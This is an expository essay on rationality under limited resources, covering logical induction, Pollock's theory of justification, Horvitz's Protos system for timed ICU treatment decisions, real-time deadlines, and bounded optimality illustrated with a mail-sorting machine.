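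Suppose a trader buys a share in φ for 30 cents. Until the deductive process settles φ, the trader could gain 70 cents or lose 30, and both possibilities count in valuing its position. Once a proof of φ appears, only the gain counts. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues call any sequence of prices that meets this criterion a logical inductor.

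They also give an algorithm that meets it. The algorithm adds traders day by day from a list of all the efficient ones. It gives each trader a budget, which limits its losses to a fixed sum, and combines their orders into those of a single large trader. It then searches for prices at which the large trader could gain almost nothing from that day's orders, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The permitted gain is half a dollar on the first day, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third and so on, so the total never exceeds a dollar.

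#### What the criterion guarantees

The price of each sentence approaches a limit. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents for ever, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at 40 and sell it at 60, making unlimited profits while never risking more than 40 cents. The limiting prices also obey the standard laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction.

Prices can also become accurate long before the proofs arrive. Suppose a short program generates an endless list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, all of which the deductive process will eventually prove, for example that a certain computation never gives a result above 100 for the input 1, for the input 2, and so on. If the market went on pricing such sentences at 50 cents, a trader could buy a share in one, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and buy another. A logical inductor's prices rule out such repeated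 profits, so its price for φₙ on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proof of each φₙ takes vastly longer than n days.

No such shortcut seems to exist for a far digit of π. If efficient traders cannot predict the digits, the day-n price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 0.1 as n grows. If the price stayed at 0.15, a trader could sell shares in one digit after another and make an average of about five cents on each. The price for any one digit stays close to 0.1 until the deductive process computes that digit, then moves to 0 or 1.

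A share that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7 is worth either a dollar or nothing, even while it is priced at ten cents and nobody can tell which. Its payoff follows the fixed standard of correctness, while its price depends on how much reasoning has been done. Someone who had to answer yes or no when the price was ten cents should say "it is not a 7". If the digit is a 7, her answer is incorrect but reasonable.

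#### What it costs and what it leaves open

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. To choose one day's prices, it has to go through every way in which the sentences involved could be true or false, and each extra sentence doubles the number of ways. Fifty sentences give more than a thousand trillion. A "day" is only a step in the calculation, and later days can take far longer to compute than earlier ones. The algorithm also does not select which questions are worth working on, so it could not compare the cost of a computation with the size of a bet, as Savage's bettor would need to.

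The guarantees concern the long run, and "Logical Induction" acknowledges that its bounds on how fast prices improve are poor. It also proves that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. A logical inductor could therefore price "1 + 1 = 2" at zero for the first billion days and still satisfy the criterion. So a price is not necessarily reasonable on the day it is given just because a logical inductor produced it. The criterion applies to a whole procedure, and is closer to what Simon called procedural rationality than to a test of single answers.

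No program can always determine when a price is close to its limit, either. If a sentence has no proof, its limiting price is below 1, so a program that could compute how close each price was to its limit would eventually identify every sentence that has no proof. The deductive process eventually lists every sentence that has one. Running both would therefore decide whether any given sentence of arithmetic is provable, which logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do. A logical inductor is thus one of the procedures that keep revising their answers without identifying one as final.

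Recent work has not removed these limits. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty. The survey illustrates the problem with programs that cooperate with each other only if they can prove a certain statement within a fixed budget. Such a program treats a statement it has almost proved the same as one it has no idea about, whereas logical induction could give them different prices. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) presents proofs of what computable inductive logics cannot do. In an earlier result of this kind, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no program can even approximate the probabilities that a 2013 proposal by Marcus Hutter and colleagues assigns to mathematical sentences.

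### Justified so far and warranted in the limit

People usually support their mathematical opinions with arguments, and the philosopher John Pollock built a theory of justification around arguments. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) holds that what an agent is justified in believing depends on the premises it has received and how far it has got in its reasoning. An agent is justified in a belief only if it has produced an argument for it and has not produced another that defeats the first. Further reasoning can therefore make a justified belief unjustified without any new premises. A belief is warranted if it would be justified once all possible relevant reasoning was complete, which Pollock calls "justification in the limit".

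What Pollock calls rebutting defeaters are reasons to deny the conclusion. His undercutting defeaters are reasons to doubt the connection between the original reason and the conclusion. For example, if something looks red, that is a reason to think it is red. Learning that it is under a red light undercuts that reason without suggesting that it is some other colour.

Both kinds of defeater apply to the argument "Every number checked so far fits Pólya's pattern, so all numbers do." Ingham's theorem was a rebutting defeater because it gave a reason to think the conclusion false. In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the Mertens conjecture, a claim about a similar running total that extensive computation had supported. Their disproof shows how an undercutting defeater would work, because it is a reason to give long runs of successful checks less weight when judging other conjectures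 of this type.

In Pollock's theory, the order in which an agent constructs its arguments does not affect which beliefs are justified. Two mathematicians who have the same premises and have constructed the same arguments are justified in believing the same things, even if one is writing in 1935 and the other in 1957. The date of an answer matters only because people usually have more arguments later. The notation Reasonable(answer, question, knowledge, resources) likewise omits the date.

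Warrant and correctness are similar but can differ. They agree for Pólya's conjecture, because complete reasoning from the axioms of arithmetic includes the disproof. However, Kurt Gödel showed that the usual axioms, if consistent, neither prove nor refute some sentences of arithmetic. Most mathematicians would say that such a sentence is either true or false, but reasoning from those axioms alone would never settle which. A logical inductor's price for it would converge to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

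Pollock also sets a strict standard for beliefs about the far digit of π. Each of the ten possible digits has a 90% probability of being wrong, but someone who therefore ruled out each one would conclude that the place has no digit. Pollock discusses a fair lottery with a million tickets, where the same reasoning implies that no ticket will win. He concludes that the arguments for each ticket losing defeat one another, so nobody is justified in believing outright that a given ticket will lose. Someone who did believe it would have to refuse a one-dollar ticket even if the prize were a billion dollars, which would give the ticket an expected value of $1,000.

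So a person with no time to compute the digit should not believe that it isn't 7, only that it very probably isn't. Pollock distinguishes what to believe from what to do. If the evidence is tied between two picnic sites, it is fine to pick one at random, though it was not fine for Jill to pick at random between drugs B and C. Giving an answer because somebody demands one is also an action, so "It is not a 7" can be a reasonable answer from someone who would not be justified in believing it.

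### Omniscience as an ideal

Some philosophers accept that nobody can be logically omniscient but still count it as part of ideal rationality. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, acknowledges that ordinary judgements about who is rational seem to count against this requirement, but argues that they are consistent with it and even provide a compelling rationale for it. Pólya's conjecture gives his position some appeal. A mathematician who had believed the conjecture and then read Haselgrove's disproof would probably have felt that she had overlooked something. The axioms she already accepted implied that the conjecture was false, and a perfect reasoner would have noticed.

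The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci argues that no interpretation of "ideally rational" makes the requirement defensible. A being with unlimited computing power would have given the conjecture a probability of 0, but a mathematician in 1935 who did the same without a disproof would have been less reasonable than a colleague who said 60%. Defenders can reply that an ideal doesn't have to tell people how to reason. David Christensen, who also treats logical omniscience as an ideal, holds that people can fall short of an ideal of rationality without deserving criticism for it.

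Christensen himself has discussed another problem, which that reply does not address. Suppose a mathematician correctly proves a theorem and then learns that somebody has probably given her a drug that makes people bad at logic without their noticing. She ought to become less confident in the theorem, but logical omniscience requires her to stay certain of it. Christensen accepts that the ideal of respecting logic conflicts here with the ideal of taking evidence about her own fallibility seriously. Critics object that his view clashes with plausible principles about what a person ought to do.

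Smithies can say instead that the theorem still has full support and that the drug only threatens the mathematician's ability to base her belief properly on that support. But if she stays certain, she also has to believe that she was lucky enough to reason well when most people in her position would not have. Critics think this belief would be irrational, and they seem to have the stronger argument, at least about human reasoners. A mathematician with good evidence that her proofs are unreliable should check them again, even the sound ones.

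Field (2021), in a review of *Unsettled Thoughts*, asks whether ideal rationality is worth bothering with if ordinary thinkers cannot achieve it. Julia Staffel, who wrote the book, thinks it is. Jackson reports in *Settling the Unsettled* that Staffel argues limited thinkers should try to approximate the Bayesian ideal, because the more rational they are, the more of the benefits of rationality they enjoy.

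Someone who is 60% confident that a digit is odd and 60% confident that it is even would pay $1.20 for two tickets, one that pays $1 if the digit is odd and one that pays $1 if it is even. Only one ticket can win, so she loses twenty cents. If she lowers both figures to 52%, she still breaks the rules of probability, but she loses only four cents.

She can make that improvement because she can see that "odd" and "even" exclude each other. The mathematician of 1935 could not see what was wrong with 60%, so she had no reason to move to 0%, even though doing so would have brought her closer to the ideal. Making beliefs consistent also takes time, and a limited reasoner may do better to spend that time on a method that gives more accurate answers, even if those answers are not fully consistent.

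For a claim that arithmetic can settle, the omniscient ideal is the same as correctness. It requires zero confidence in Pólya's conjecture in 1919, 1942 and 1958. Anyone who accepted this ideal as the only standard of rationality would have to adopt something like the excuse reading, on which 60% confidence in the conjecture was a failure in both 1935 and 1960, but with a better excuse in 1935. To explain why the excuse was better in 1935, they would have to look at which arguments a competent mathematician could have had by then, which is what the standard of reasonableness measures.

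## An emergency physician who must act before the analysis is finished

A patient who is struggling to breathe may get worse while the doctor thinks, whereas the mathematicians who wondered about Pólya's conjecture could wait decades for a disproof without harm. Horvitz argues in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* that a theory of rational choice has to account for the time and computation that reasoning takes. When delay is harmful, a rough method can have a higher expected value than a complete analysis.

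Around 1990 Eric Horvitz and his colleagues at Stanford built a program called Protos to put this idea into practice. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) illustrates the problem with a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has difficulty breathing. She may have mild respiratory distress or respiratory failure, which is much more serious. If she has respiratory failure, she runs a high risk of cardiac arrest unless doctors put her on a ventilator at once. If she has only mild distress, the ventilator won't help her, and weaning her off it may take a long time, during which she is at risk of pneumonia.

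Jill, the doctor choosing between three drugs, could get new information by waiting for a test. Protos already has its observations and gathers no more while it deliberates, so the delay comes entirely from working out what they imply.

### The treatment threshold

Let p be the probability that the patient has the serious condition. Let a be the benefit of treating somebody who has it, compared with leaving that person untreated, and b the harm of treating somebody who doesn't. The expected benefit of treatment is pa and the expected harm is (1 − p)b. Treatment is therefore the better choice when

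pa > (1 − p)b

p(a + b) > b

p > b/(a + b)

The last fraction is the treatment threshold, p*. If a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, p* is 0.5/1.3, or about 0.385. A doctor who puts the probability at 0.45 should treat.

Now suppose the treatment does less good the later it starts, so that after some delay a has fallen to 0.4. The harm of treating a patient who doesn't need it is still 0.5, so the threshold rises to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556. The doctor has learned nothing new about the patient and her probability is still 0.45, but that no longer justifies treatment.

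Urgency ends up counting against treatment because delay has already removed part of the benefit that made the risk worth taking. In *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, Horvitz (1990) assigns a value of 1.0 to correctly leaving a patient off the ventilator, 0.7 to ventilating her needlessly, 0.4 to ventilating a patient in respiratory failure and 0.05 to failing to do so. That makes a equal to 0.35 and b equal to 0.3, so the threshold starts at about 0.46. As delay lowers the 0.4 towards 0.05, a approaches zero and the threshold approaches 1, so eventually only near-certainty would justify the ventilator.

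The better answer is "treat" at first and "don't treat" later, but these are answers to different questions, as with Jill's choices on different days. Treatment that starts ten minutes later is a different action with different results, so the change only appears to support the strong reading.

### Measuring the cost of delay

To apply the threshold, Protos needs figures for how fast the values fall. Horvitz and Rutledge (1991), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, describe how they obtained these figures with a method from the decision analyst Ronald Howard. The person answering imagines having the acute illness and receiving treatment at a certain time. He then compares this with a cure that works instantly with probability 1 − p but kills him at once, without pain, with probability p. The interviewer looks for the value of p at which he finds the two options equally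 attractive, and the utility of the treatment at that time is 1 − p. A utility of 0.4, for example, means that he would accept a 60% risk of immediate death for the chance to be cured instantly.

The interviewer repeats the question for later and later treatment times. If the acceptable risk rises from 60% to 60.1% when treatment starts ten seconds later, the delay has reduced utility by 0.001. Howard measures such losses in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. The ten-second delay equals 1,000 micromorts, or 100 per second.

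Horvitz and Rutledge fitted simple curves to the answers so that Protos could look up the harm from any delay. They also tried formulas that adjusted the curves for a patient's age, heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. Geoffrey Rutledge was himself the emergency physician who supplied the judgements. He answered for imaginary patients, and another doctor or a real patient might have given quite different numbers. Any claim that Protos stopped at the right moment depends on these numbers, because they determine the threshold.

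### How Protos narrows down a probability

Protos stores its medical knowledge as belief networks. A belief network is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain, such as a disease or a blood pressure reading, and arrows show which nodes directly affect the probabilities of others. ALARM, a network for intensive care, has 37 nodes. Once somebody enters the observations, the network and the laws of probability determine the probability of each disease. Computing that probability can take a very long time because the problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case.

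Protos uses a method called bounded conditioning. Loops in the network, where two nodes are connected by more than one path, cause much of the difficulty. The method picks a few nodes on the loops and assigns each a value, which breaks the loops and leaves a problem that is easy to solve. It has to do this for every combination of values. One choice of five nodes in ALARM produces 144 of these smaller problems.

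Each combination's weight is its probability given the observations, and Protos solves the heaviest combinations first. Suppose the combinations solved so far have a total weight of 0.7 and contribute 0.3 to the probability of respiratory failure. The rest have a total weight of 0.3 and could contribute anything from 0 to 0.3, so the final probability must lie between 0.3 and 0.6. Each further solution narrows this range. This makes bounded conditioning an anytime algorithm, meaning that it has a usable answer whenever somebody interrupts it.

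In a typical run on ALARM, Horvitz and colleagues found that the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds. After 72 seconds it was about 0.25. (The computer ran at 17 megahertz, and a modern one would be far faster.)

### When Protos stops

Protos alternates between working on the probability and asking whether to go on. The controller, which its designers call a metareasoner, estimates the value of computation:

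Value of computation = expected value of the best action after more thinking, allowing for the delay − value of the best action now

If the result is zero or less, Protos stops and recommends an action. It treats the midpoint of the bounds as the probability and compares it with the current threshold.

The controller can calculate how much the next step will narrow the gap, but not where the new bounds will fall. It gives equal probability to every position inside the old bounds. Suppose the bounds are 0.2 and 0.6, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.5 as before. The midpoint is 0.4, just above the threshold of 0.385, and treating now is worth 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.02 more than not treating. Another step would halve the gap, leaving the new midpoint somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5. The doctor could then treat only if the new midpoint was above the threshold.

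If the extra step took no time, this flexibility would raise the expected value from 0.02 to about 0.043. If the delay reduced a from 0.8 to 0.75, the expected value would be about 0.031, so the value of computation would be 0.011 and Protos should continue computing. If the delay reduced a to 0.6, the expected value would be about 0.006. Computing further would lose 0.014, so Protos should recommend treatment at once, even though the true probability could be on either side of the threshold.

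Protos can also stop when the upper bound on the probability falls below the threshold or the lower bound rises above it, because further work could not change the recommendation.

### What Protos recommended

Horvitz and Rutledge used Protos with the ALARM network on a patient who had either a life-threatening respiratory condition that required dangerous ventilation therapy or a minor reaction that usually clears up with minor treatment. After 20 seconds, the value of further computation reached zero, and Protos recommended against the dangerous therapy. When the researchers let the computation finish, the final probability supported the same action, so a computer that could do the whole analysis instantly would have given the same advice.

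They repeated the run with a lower penalty for delay. Protos now ran for 40 seconds, until the upper bound fell below the threshold, and again recommended against the therapy. The first recommendation had been a sensible bet, and the extra 20 seconds of computation proved it without changing what the doctor should do.

In a third case the patient had very low blood pressure and a very fast heartbeat. The cause was either congestive heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, or hypovolaemia, a dangerous shortage of blood volume. Doctors treat heart failure with a diuretic to remove fluid, but treat hypovolaemia by adding fluid, and either mistake can kill. Protos reasoned for 115 seconds and recommended treating for heart failure. When the researchers lowered the patient's blood pressure, Protos raised the loss in value of treating heart failure from 0.1% to 0.8% for each second of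 delay, and made the same recommendation after 30 seconds.

An early answer sometimes differs from the one a complete analysis would give. In his thesis, Horvitz describes a choice between hypovolaemia and left-ventricular failure, a weakness of the heart's main pumping chamber. Protos had to account for a new observation that the pressure in the large veins near the heart was normal. It stopped after 89 seconds, having solved 11 of 108 smaller problems, and recommended treating for hypovolaemia. A complete analysis, if it had taken no time, would have recommended treating for left-ventricular failure.

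The moving threshold does not explain this disagreement. The utilities in the example put the threshold for treating left-ventricular failure at 0.80 initially and at about 0.81 after 89 seconds. The finished probability must have been above 0.82 to give the value that Horvitz reports for the ideal action. Protos stopped with a midpoint on the wrong side of the threshold, so by the network's own specification its answer was incorrect when it was given, as well as in retrospect.

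It was still better than waiting for the correct probability. Horvitz scored each policy by the expected utility of the action it led to, using the finished probability as the reference. The table includes two of his other cases. The last column counts the time a complete analysis would really have taken, which was 865 seconds in the first case.

| Decision | Protos stopped after | Complete analysis with no delay | Protos | Complete analysis with its real delay |
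|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-ventricular failure or hypovolaemia, high venous pressure | 9 seconds | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Left-ventricular failure or hypovolaemia, normal venous pressure | 89 seconds | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Congestive heart failure or pneumonia | Almost the full analysis | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the unfinished analysis lost 0.02 compared with a perfect computer but gained 0.03 compared with the only complete analysis possible. In the third row, Protos gained nothing because the threshold stayed between the bounds until the analysis was nearly finished.

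Another of Horvitz's cases does depend on the threshold. The patient had either pneumonia or a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. Protos recommended treating for pneumonia, as would a complete analysis that took no time. But by the time the computer had finished calculating the exact probability, the best choice would have been to treat for an embolism, because the delay had eliminated the advantage of treating for pneumonia.

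These cases fit the two-standard reading well. The patient either had left-ventricular failure or did not, and the network assigned it one exact probability, no matter when anybody computed it. Protos's recommendation after 89 seconds did not match that probability, but a competent reasoner with the same bounds and stakes could have defended it. Nobody would blame Protos any more than a sorting program, but here the particular answer is reasonable as well as the procedure. Anyone who had to choose a treatment after 89 seconds with only those bounds would have needed a standard other than the exact probability.

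Horvitz chose the cases in his experiments to illustrate how Protos behaves, so the results are not evidence about patient care. He says he assumed higher stakes and faster losses than most medical situations involve, because his networks were otherwise too simple to need this kind of control. Horvitz and Rutledge also acknowledge that other algorithms could solve these networks exactly in less time than bounded conditioning needed. Doctors with one of those algorithms would have had less reason to stop early, so how long it is reasonable to think depends on the tools available as well as on the patient.

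### Good's type II rationality and the regress

Horvitz and colleagues report that I. J. Good, who proposed the idea of "dynamic" probabilities, distinguished two types of rationality in 1952. Type I rationality means reasoning in accordance with the axioms of decision theory, however much time and effort that takes. Type II rationality, the standard Protos is designed to meet, means maximising expected utility after subtracting the losses from the time and effort spent thinking.

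Under type I, Savage's bettor must work out the digit of π before betting, but under type II she may bet at once. Similarly, a type I reasoner in Protos's position would use the exact probability of respiratory failure, while a type II reasoner could stop after 20 seconds.

A well-known objection to type II rationality is that working out how long to think also takes time. A reasoner who wants to account for all the time spent thinking should first work out how long to spend deciding how long to think, and before that how long to spend on working that out, and so on without end. If each step were as hard as the original problem, the patient would die before the physician started working on it.

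Horvitz replies that deciding whether to continue is usually much easier than finding the probability of heart failure. Protos has to work through a large network to find the probability, but it can decide whether to continue by putting the current bounds, the expected narrowing and the values of the four possible outcomes into a short formula. It looks only one step ahead, as if it would have to act immediately afterwards, and includes the time taken by this estimate when calculating the harm from delay. Protos can also skip most of this calculation by using a cruder check, based on how quickly the bounds have narrowed in earlier cases, which lets it act immediately when further analysis is unlikely to be worthwhile.

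He adds that the regress would matter in practice only if small errors in the estimate often led to bad stopping decisions, which he found they seldom did in his models. In principle, the series of steps might also behave like an infinite sum whose first few terms come close to the total. But he accepts that the regress is a serious problem for anyone trying to prove that a decision procedure is absolutely optimal.

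The one-step estimate isn't optimal. In the 89-second case, the value of computation rose above zero again at 120 seconds, which was further ahead than Protos looked. Horvitz and Rutledge also describe the opposite fault, in which a program can keep computing because each further step looks worthwhile, even though the expected value of its eventual action keeps falling. They also found cases in which greater urgency made Protos compute for longer, because the threshold moved at about the same pace as the bounds and stayed between them. They responded with versions that look two or more steps ahead, which make fewer such errors but take more time.

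The reply shows that a limited reasoner can take into account the losses from thinking longer without getting stuck. It does not show that Protos maximises expected utility with every such loss included, as strict type II rationality demands. The network, the values and the speed of the computer determine the best time for Protos to stop thinking about this patient, but Protos can only estimate it. The distinction between a correct answer and a reasonable one therefore applies to the stopping time as well as to the diagnosis.

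### Working out a rule in advance

Another way to save time in an emergency is to do most of the thinking before the patient arrives. Horvitz suggests storing rules that give an action for each set of observations. A stored rule may serve some patients less well than a fresh analysis would, but the doctor can apply it immediately. He also speculates that some of the shortcuts people use may be approximate solutions to the problem of acting with limited resources.

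*What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (1997), by the physicians Lee Green and David Mehr, describes what became a standard example of such a short cut. Doctors at a Michigan hospital were sending about 90% of patients with suspected heart attacks to the coronary care unit, including many who did not need it. The researchers gave the doctors a chart for looking up a patient's probability of acute heart disease. Decisions improved and stayed better after the researchers took the chart away. The doctors had apparently learned which signs to look for and did not need the exact probabilities.

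This led to a rule with at most three questions. If the electrocardiogram shows a particular change in its ST segment, the patient goes to the coronary care unit. If it does not, and chest pain is not the main complaint, the patient goes to an ordinary bed. For the remaining patients, the doctor checks a short list of other warning signs and sends the patient to the coronary care unit if any one is present. Among patients from the hospital, the rule detected more heart attacks than the doctors' own decisions had, with fewer false alarms.

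This evidence is encouraging but limited. The patients came from one setting, few had had a heart attack, and sorting them into the right beds doesn't show that more of them survive. The rule also saves less thinking time than the comparison with Protos might suggest, since looking up a number in a chart is quick. Its main advantage is that doctors can remember it and see why it gives the answer it does.

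Later researchers have tested short rules for chest pain in randomised trials. In *The HEART Pathway Randomized Trial* (2015), Simon Mahler and colleagues assigned 282 patients with symptoms of a possible heart attack to usual care or to a pathway combining a simple five-part score with two blood tests three hours apart. Doctors sent about 40% of the pathway group home early, compared with 18% of the usual-care group. None of the patients the pathway identified for early discharge had a major cardiac event within 30 days. But only about 56 people in the pathway group went home early. Even if the true event rate among such patients were 5%, a group that small would have roughly a 6% chance of having no events.

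## A mail-sorting machine that must answer before the next letter arrives

A doctor who works out the right diagnosis an hour too late has still worked out the right diagnosis. Engineers who build control systems define correctness in a way that seems to conflict with this. Stankovic, in *Strategic Directions in Real-Time and Embedded Systems*, defines a real-time system as one whose correctness depends on both its logical results and when it produces them. Shin and Ramanathan, in *Real-Time Computing*, say the same about the correctness of a single computation. The strong reading might therefore be true, at least of machines.

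### Hard, firm and soft deadlines

An antilock braking program repeatedly reads the pedal pressure and the speed of each wheel, works out whether a wheel has locked, and if so adjusts the brake valves. If the result comes too late, the car may already be spinning. Shin and Ramanathan call a deadline hard if missing it could be catastrophic, as in this case. A deadline is firm if a late result is useless but the delay causes no severe harm, as with many database transactions. All other deadlines are soft, meaning a late result loses value gradually.

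The deadlines come from the job the system has to do. In one example, an air-defence system must destroy an incoming missile within 15 seconds of detecting it. To do so, it has to identify the missile within 0.2 seconds, assign an interceptor within five seconds of detection and launch it within another half second. These deadlines in turn set deadlines for smaller steps.

A system can finish all its work sooner and still miss a deadline. Shin and Ramanathan describe six tasks that share two processors, where one task must finish by time 16 and another by time 31. One schedule finishes all six by time 26, but the task due at time 16 is late. Another schedule takes until time 31 and meets both deadlines. The first schedule would be better if only the total time mattered, but a real-time system has to use the second.

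### Putting the deadline in the specification

The engineers' definition is compatible with a fixed standard if the specification covers time as well as output. A real-time specification says which combinations of output and running time are acceptable:

Correct((output, time taken), question)

Suppose the specification for a car's brakes requires the program to open a valve within 50 milliseconds of a wheel locking. Opening it after 40 milliseconds is correct, and after 90 is incorrect. An investigator who reads the car's log ten years later should reach the same verdict as one who reads it that afternoon.

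The strong reading requires two conflicting correct answers, and a late response doesn't provide them. After 90 milliseconds, "open the valve" fails the specification, but that doesn't make "keep the valve closed" correct.

A specification could make the correct answer change with time. It might require a mail sorter to send a certain letter to bin 7 if it acts within two seconds, and to a reject bin if it acts later. "Bin 7" would then be correct after one second and "reject" after three. But both rules were in the specification from the start, and they are as consistent with each other as "stop on red" and "go on green".

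This reply may seem too easy, because it could turn almost any dependence on time into a fixed standard. A defender of the strong reading could insist that the answer is the output alone, and that its correctness varies with the running time. The strong reading would then be true of specifications with deadlines, but only because the people who wrote them chose to require different things at different times. It would not support the claim that "bacteria" was the correct diagnosis on Monday, since what is in a patient's blood is not set by a specification.

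With a soft deadline, a result loses value gradually, so there may be no sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable times. The engineer can still assign a fixed value to each combination of output and time. Russell and Subramanian represent every kind of deadline this way in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They point out that a deadline and a starter's pistol both mark a moment in time and differ only in whether it is better to act before or after it.

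People also accept systems that sometimes miss their deadlines. Stankovic imagines a customer choosing between a $50 video player that occasionally drops a frame and a $400 player that its makers have certified will never drop one. A dropped frame is a failure under the player's specification, but the cheaper player may still be the sensible purchase.

### Answers that improve with running time

A program with an unpredictable deadline needs an answer ready whenever the deadline arrives. Algorithms that provide this, such as the method Protos used to narrow down a probability, are called anytime algorithms, a name Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced in a 1988 paper on planning under time limits. Many chess programs similarly search one move ahead, then two, then three, and if time runs out, they play the best move from the last search they completed.

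The performance profile of such a program is a curve showing the quality of its answer at each possible stopping time. If the program keeps the best answer so far, the curve never falls. It may rise steeply at first and then flatten, or jump whenever the program finishes a stage.

Some programs have no useful answer until they finish, but can adapt their method if they know the time limit in advance. If a sorter uses one such program to clean up the image of an envelope and another to read the postcode, extra time for cleaning leaves less time for reading. Shlomo Zilberstein and Stuart Russell showed that for many systems built from such programs, the computation needed to find the best division of time grows only in proportion to the number of programs.

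### Choosing classifiers for the mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian illustrate their theory with a machine that scans the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. If the machine has neither sorted nor rejected a letter when the next one arrives, the letters jam. In their model, the arrival of the next letter signals the machine, which can respond at once with the best answer it has.

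Suppose the machine can run three classifiers, which are programs that read the postcode and choose a bin.

| Classifier | Running time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 second | 70% |
| Medium | 3 seconds | 85% |
| Slow | 8 seconds | 95% |

The machine should use the medium classifier if a letter arrives every four seconds, because the slow one would never finish before the next letter, but it should use the slow one if a letter arrives every ten seconds. Russell and Subramanian prove the general rule that a machine with a known deadline should run the single most accurate procedure that finishes in time.

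Sometimes there is no deadline, but each second of running time reduces the value of the result by the same amount. The best procedure is then the one with the highest accuracy after subtracting this loss. Let a correctly sorted letter be worth 1 and the loss per second be c. Moving from the quick to the medium classifier gains 0.15 in accuracy for two extra seconds, which is worthwhile if c is below 0.075. Moving from the medium to the slow one gains 0.10 for five extra seconds, which is worthwhile only if c is below 0.02.

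An unpredictable deadline makes it useful to run more than one classifier. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. The quick classifier finishes in time for 90% of letters and is right about 70% of those:

0.9 × 0.70 = 63%

If the machine runs the quick classifier and then the medium one, it has the quick answer after one second and the medium answer after four. The deadline falls between those times for 30% of letters, and after both for 60%:

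(0.3 × 0.70) + (0.6 × 0.85) = 72%

The same calculation for the other possible programs gives:

| Program | Letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Slow only | 19% |
| Medium only | 59.5% |
| Quick only | 63% |
| Quick, then slow | 65.5% |
| Quick, then medium | 72% |

The program that uses the most accurate classifier performs worst, because that classifier finishes in time for only a fifth of the letters. Adding this slow classifier after the other two would not help, since it would finish at 12 seconds.

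The best program still sends 18% of letters to the wrong bin and has no answer for another 10%. Suppose the machine sends a letter for Leeds to the bin for Luton because the next letter arrived after two seconds. The answer was incorrect because the letter was addressed to Leeds throughout, but the machine could not have read the address more accurately in two seconds or predicted that the next letter would arrive so soon. The two-standard reading fits both the judgement that the answer was wrong given the address and the judgement that it was acceptable given what was available to the machine.

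The sorter can also show the difference between lacking time and lacking knowledge. If the machine knew in advance when each letter would arrive, it could pick the best classifier for each interval. It would then sort 75.5% correctly with the same classifiers on the same hardware:

(0.2 × 0.70) + (0.5 × 0.85) + (0.2 × 0.95) = 75.5%

For example, when the deadline falls between three and four seconds, the medium classifier would have finished if run alone, but the best program has only the quick classifier's answer. In hindsight, running the quick classifier first looks like a mistake for that letter, although it was the right policy for the whole stream of letters.

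#### The reject bin

So far a letter without an answer has counted as zero. Russell and Subramanian also allow the machine to reject a letter immediately, which is better than sending it to the wrong town. Suppose rejection is worth 0.75, perhaps because a clerk will sort the letter by hand the next day. The quick classifier's answer is worth only 0.70, so the machine should reject a letter instead of relying on it. The best program then runs only the medium classifier and rejects any letter whose deadline comes first:

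(0.3 × 0.75) + (0.7 × 0.85) = 0.82

Like drug A in Jill's case, "reject" is sometimes the most reasonable answer available, even though it is never the bin written on the envelope.

#### The simulation

Russell and Subramanian tested the idea on a simulated sorter with 40 neural networks, whose running times ranged from 1 to 40 seconds. They assumed that a network that ran for t seconds had an accuracy of 1 − e^(−0.9t), so a one-second network was right about 59% of the time and a two-second network about 83%. They based the example on a real machine from 1992, which used a single network.

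The best sequence of networks outperformed the best single network by about 7% at the arrival rate that suited both, around six letters a minute, without extra computing power. Its advantage grew when letters arrived less regularly. Choosing a network that would finish for half the letters worked about as well as the best single network when letters came quickly, but much worse when they came slowly. These gains depend on the assumed accuracy curve, so a real sorter might not improve by 7%.

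### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian use the sorter to explain a general standard for limited machines. They first describe a perfectly rational agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has observed. Such an agent would choose the best bin without taking time to think. They define it with an agent function, a rule that specifies the agent's action at each moment for every possible series of observations. Doing nothing while the program is still running counts as an action.

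Many agent functions are impossible to implement on a given machine. A chess program that searches every continuation might eventually find the best move, but it could take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on time. Russell and Subramanian therefore call a function computable if some program eventually returns the right output, and feasible on a machine if some program running on that machine returns it when it is due.

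Let M be the machine and L(M) the set of programs it can run. Let **E** be a collection of environments, each with a probability p(E), and let U(l, M, E) be the utility of what happens when the machine runs program l in environment E. The value of the program is its average utility:

V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) × U(l, M, E)

A program l* is bounded-optimal if no program the machine can run has a higher value:

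l* = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all l in L(M)

In the example with three classifiers, the environments are streams of letters with different arrival times. "Quick, then medium" has the highest value among the available sequences, though a better program might exist if the machine could run any program. The formula accounts for time through utility, which is zero when the machine chooses a bin too late.

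This definition helps with the regress in Good's type II rationality because it compares complete programs instead of the reasoning behind each decision. Half a second spent estimating the value of computation lowers a program's score just as half a second spent reading a postcode does. The best program can therefore be one that follows a fixed sequence and never calculates how long to compute. Russell and Subramanian note that the two standards coincide if the designer has to consider only one decision in one situation.

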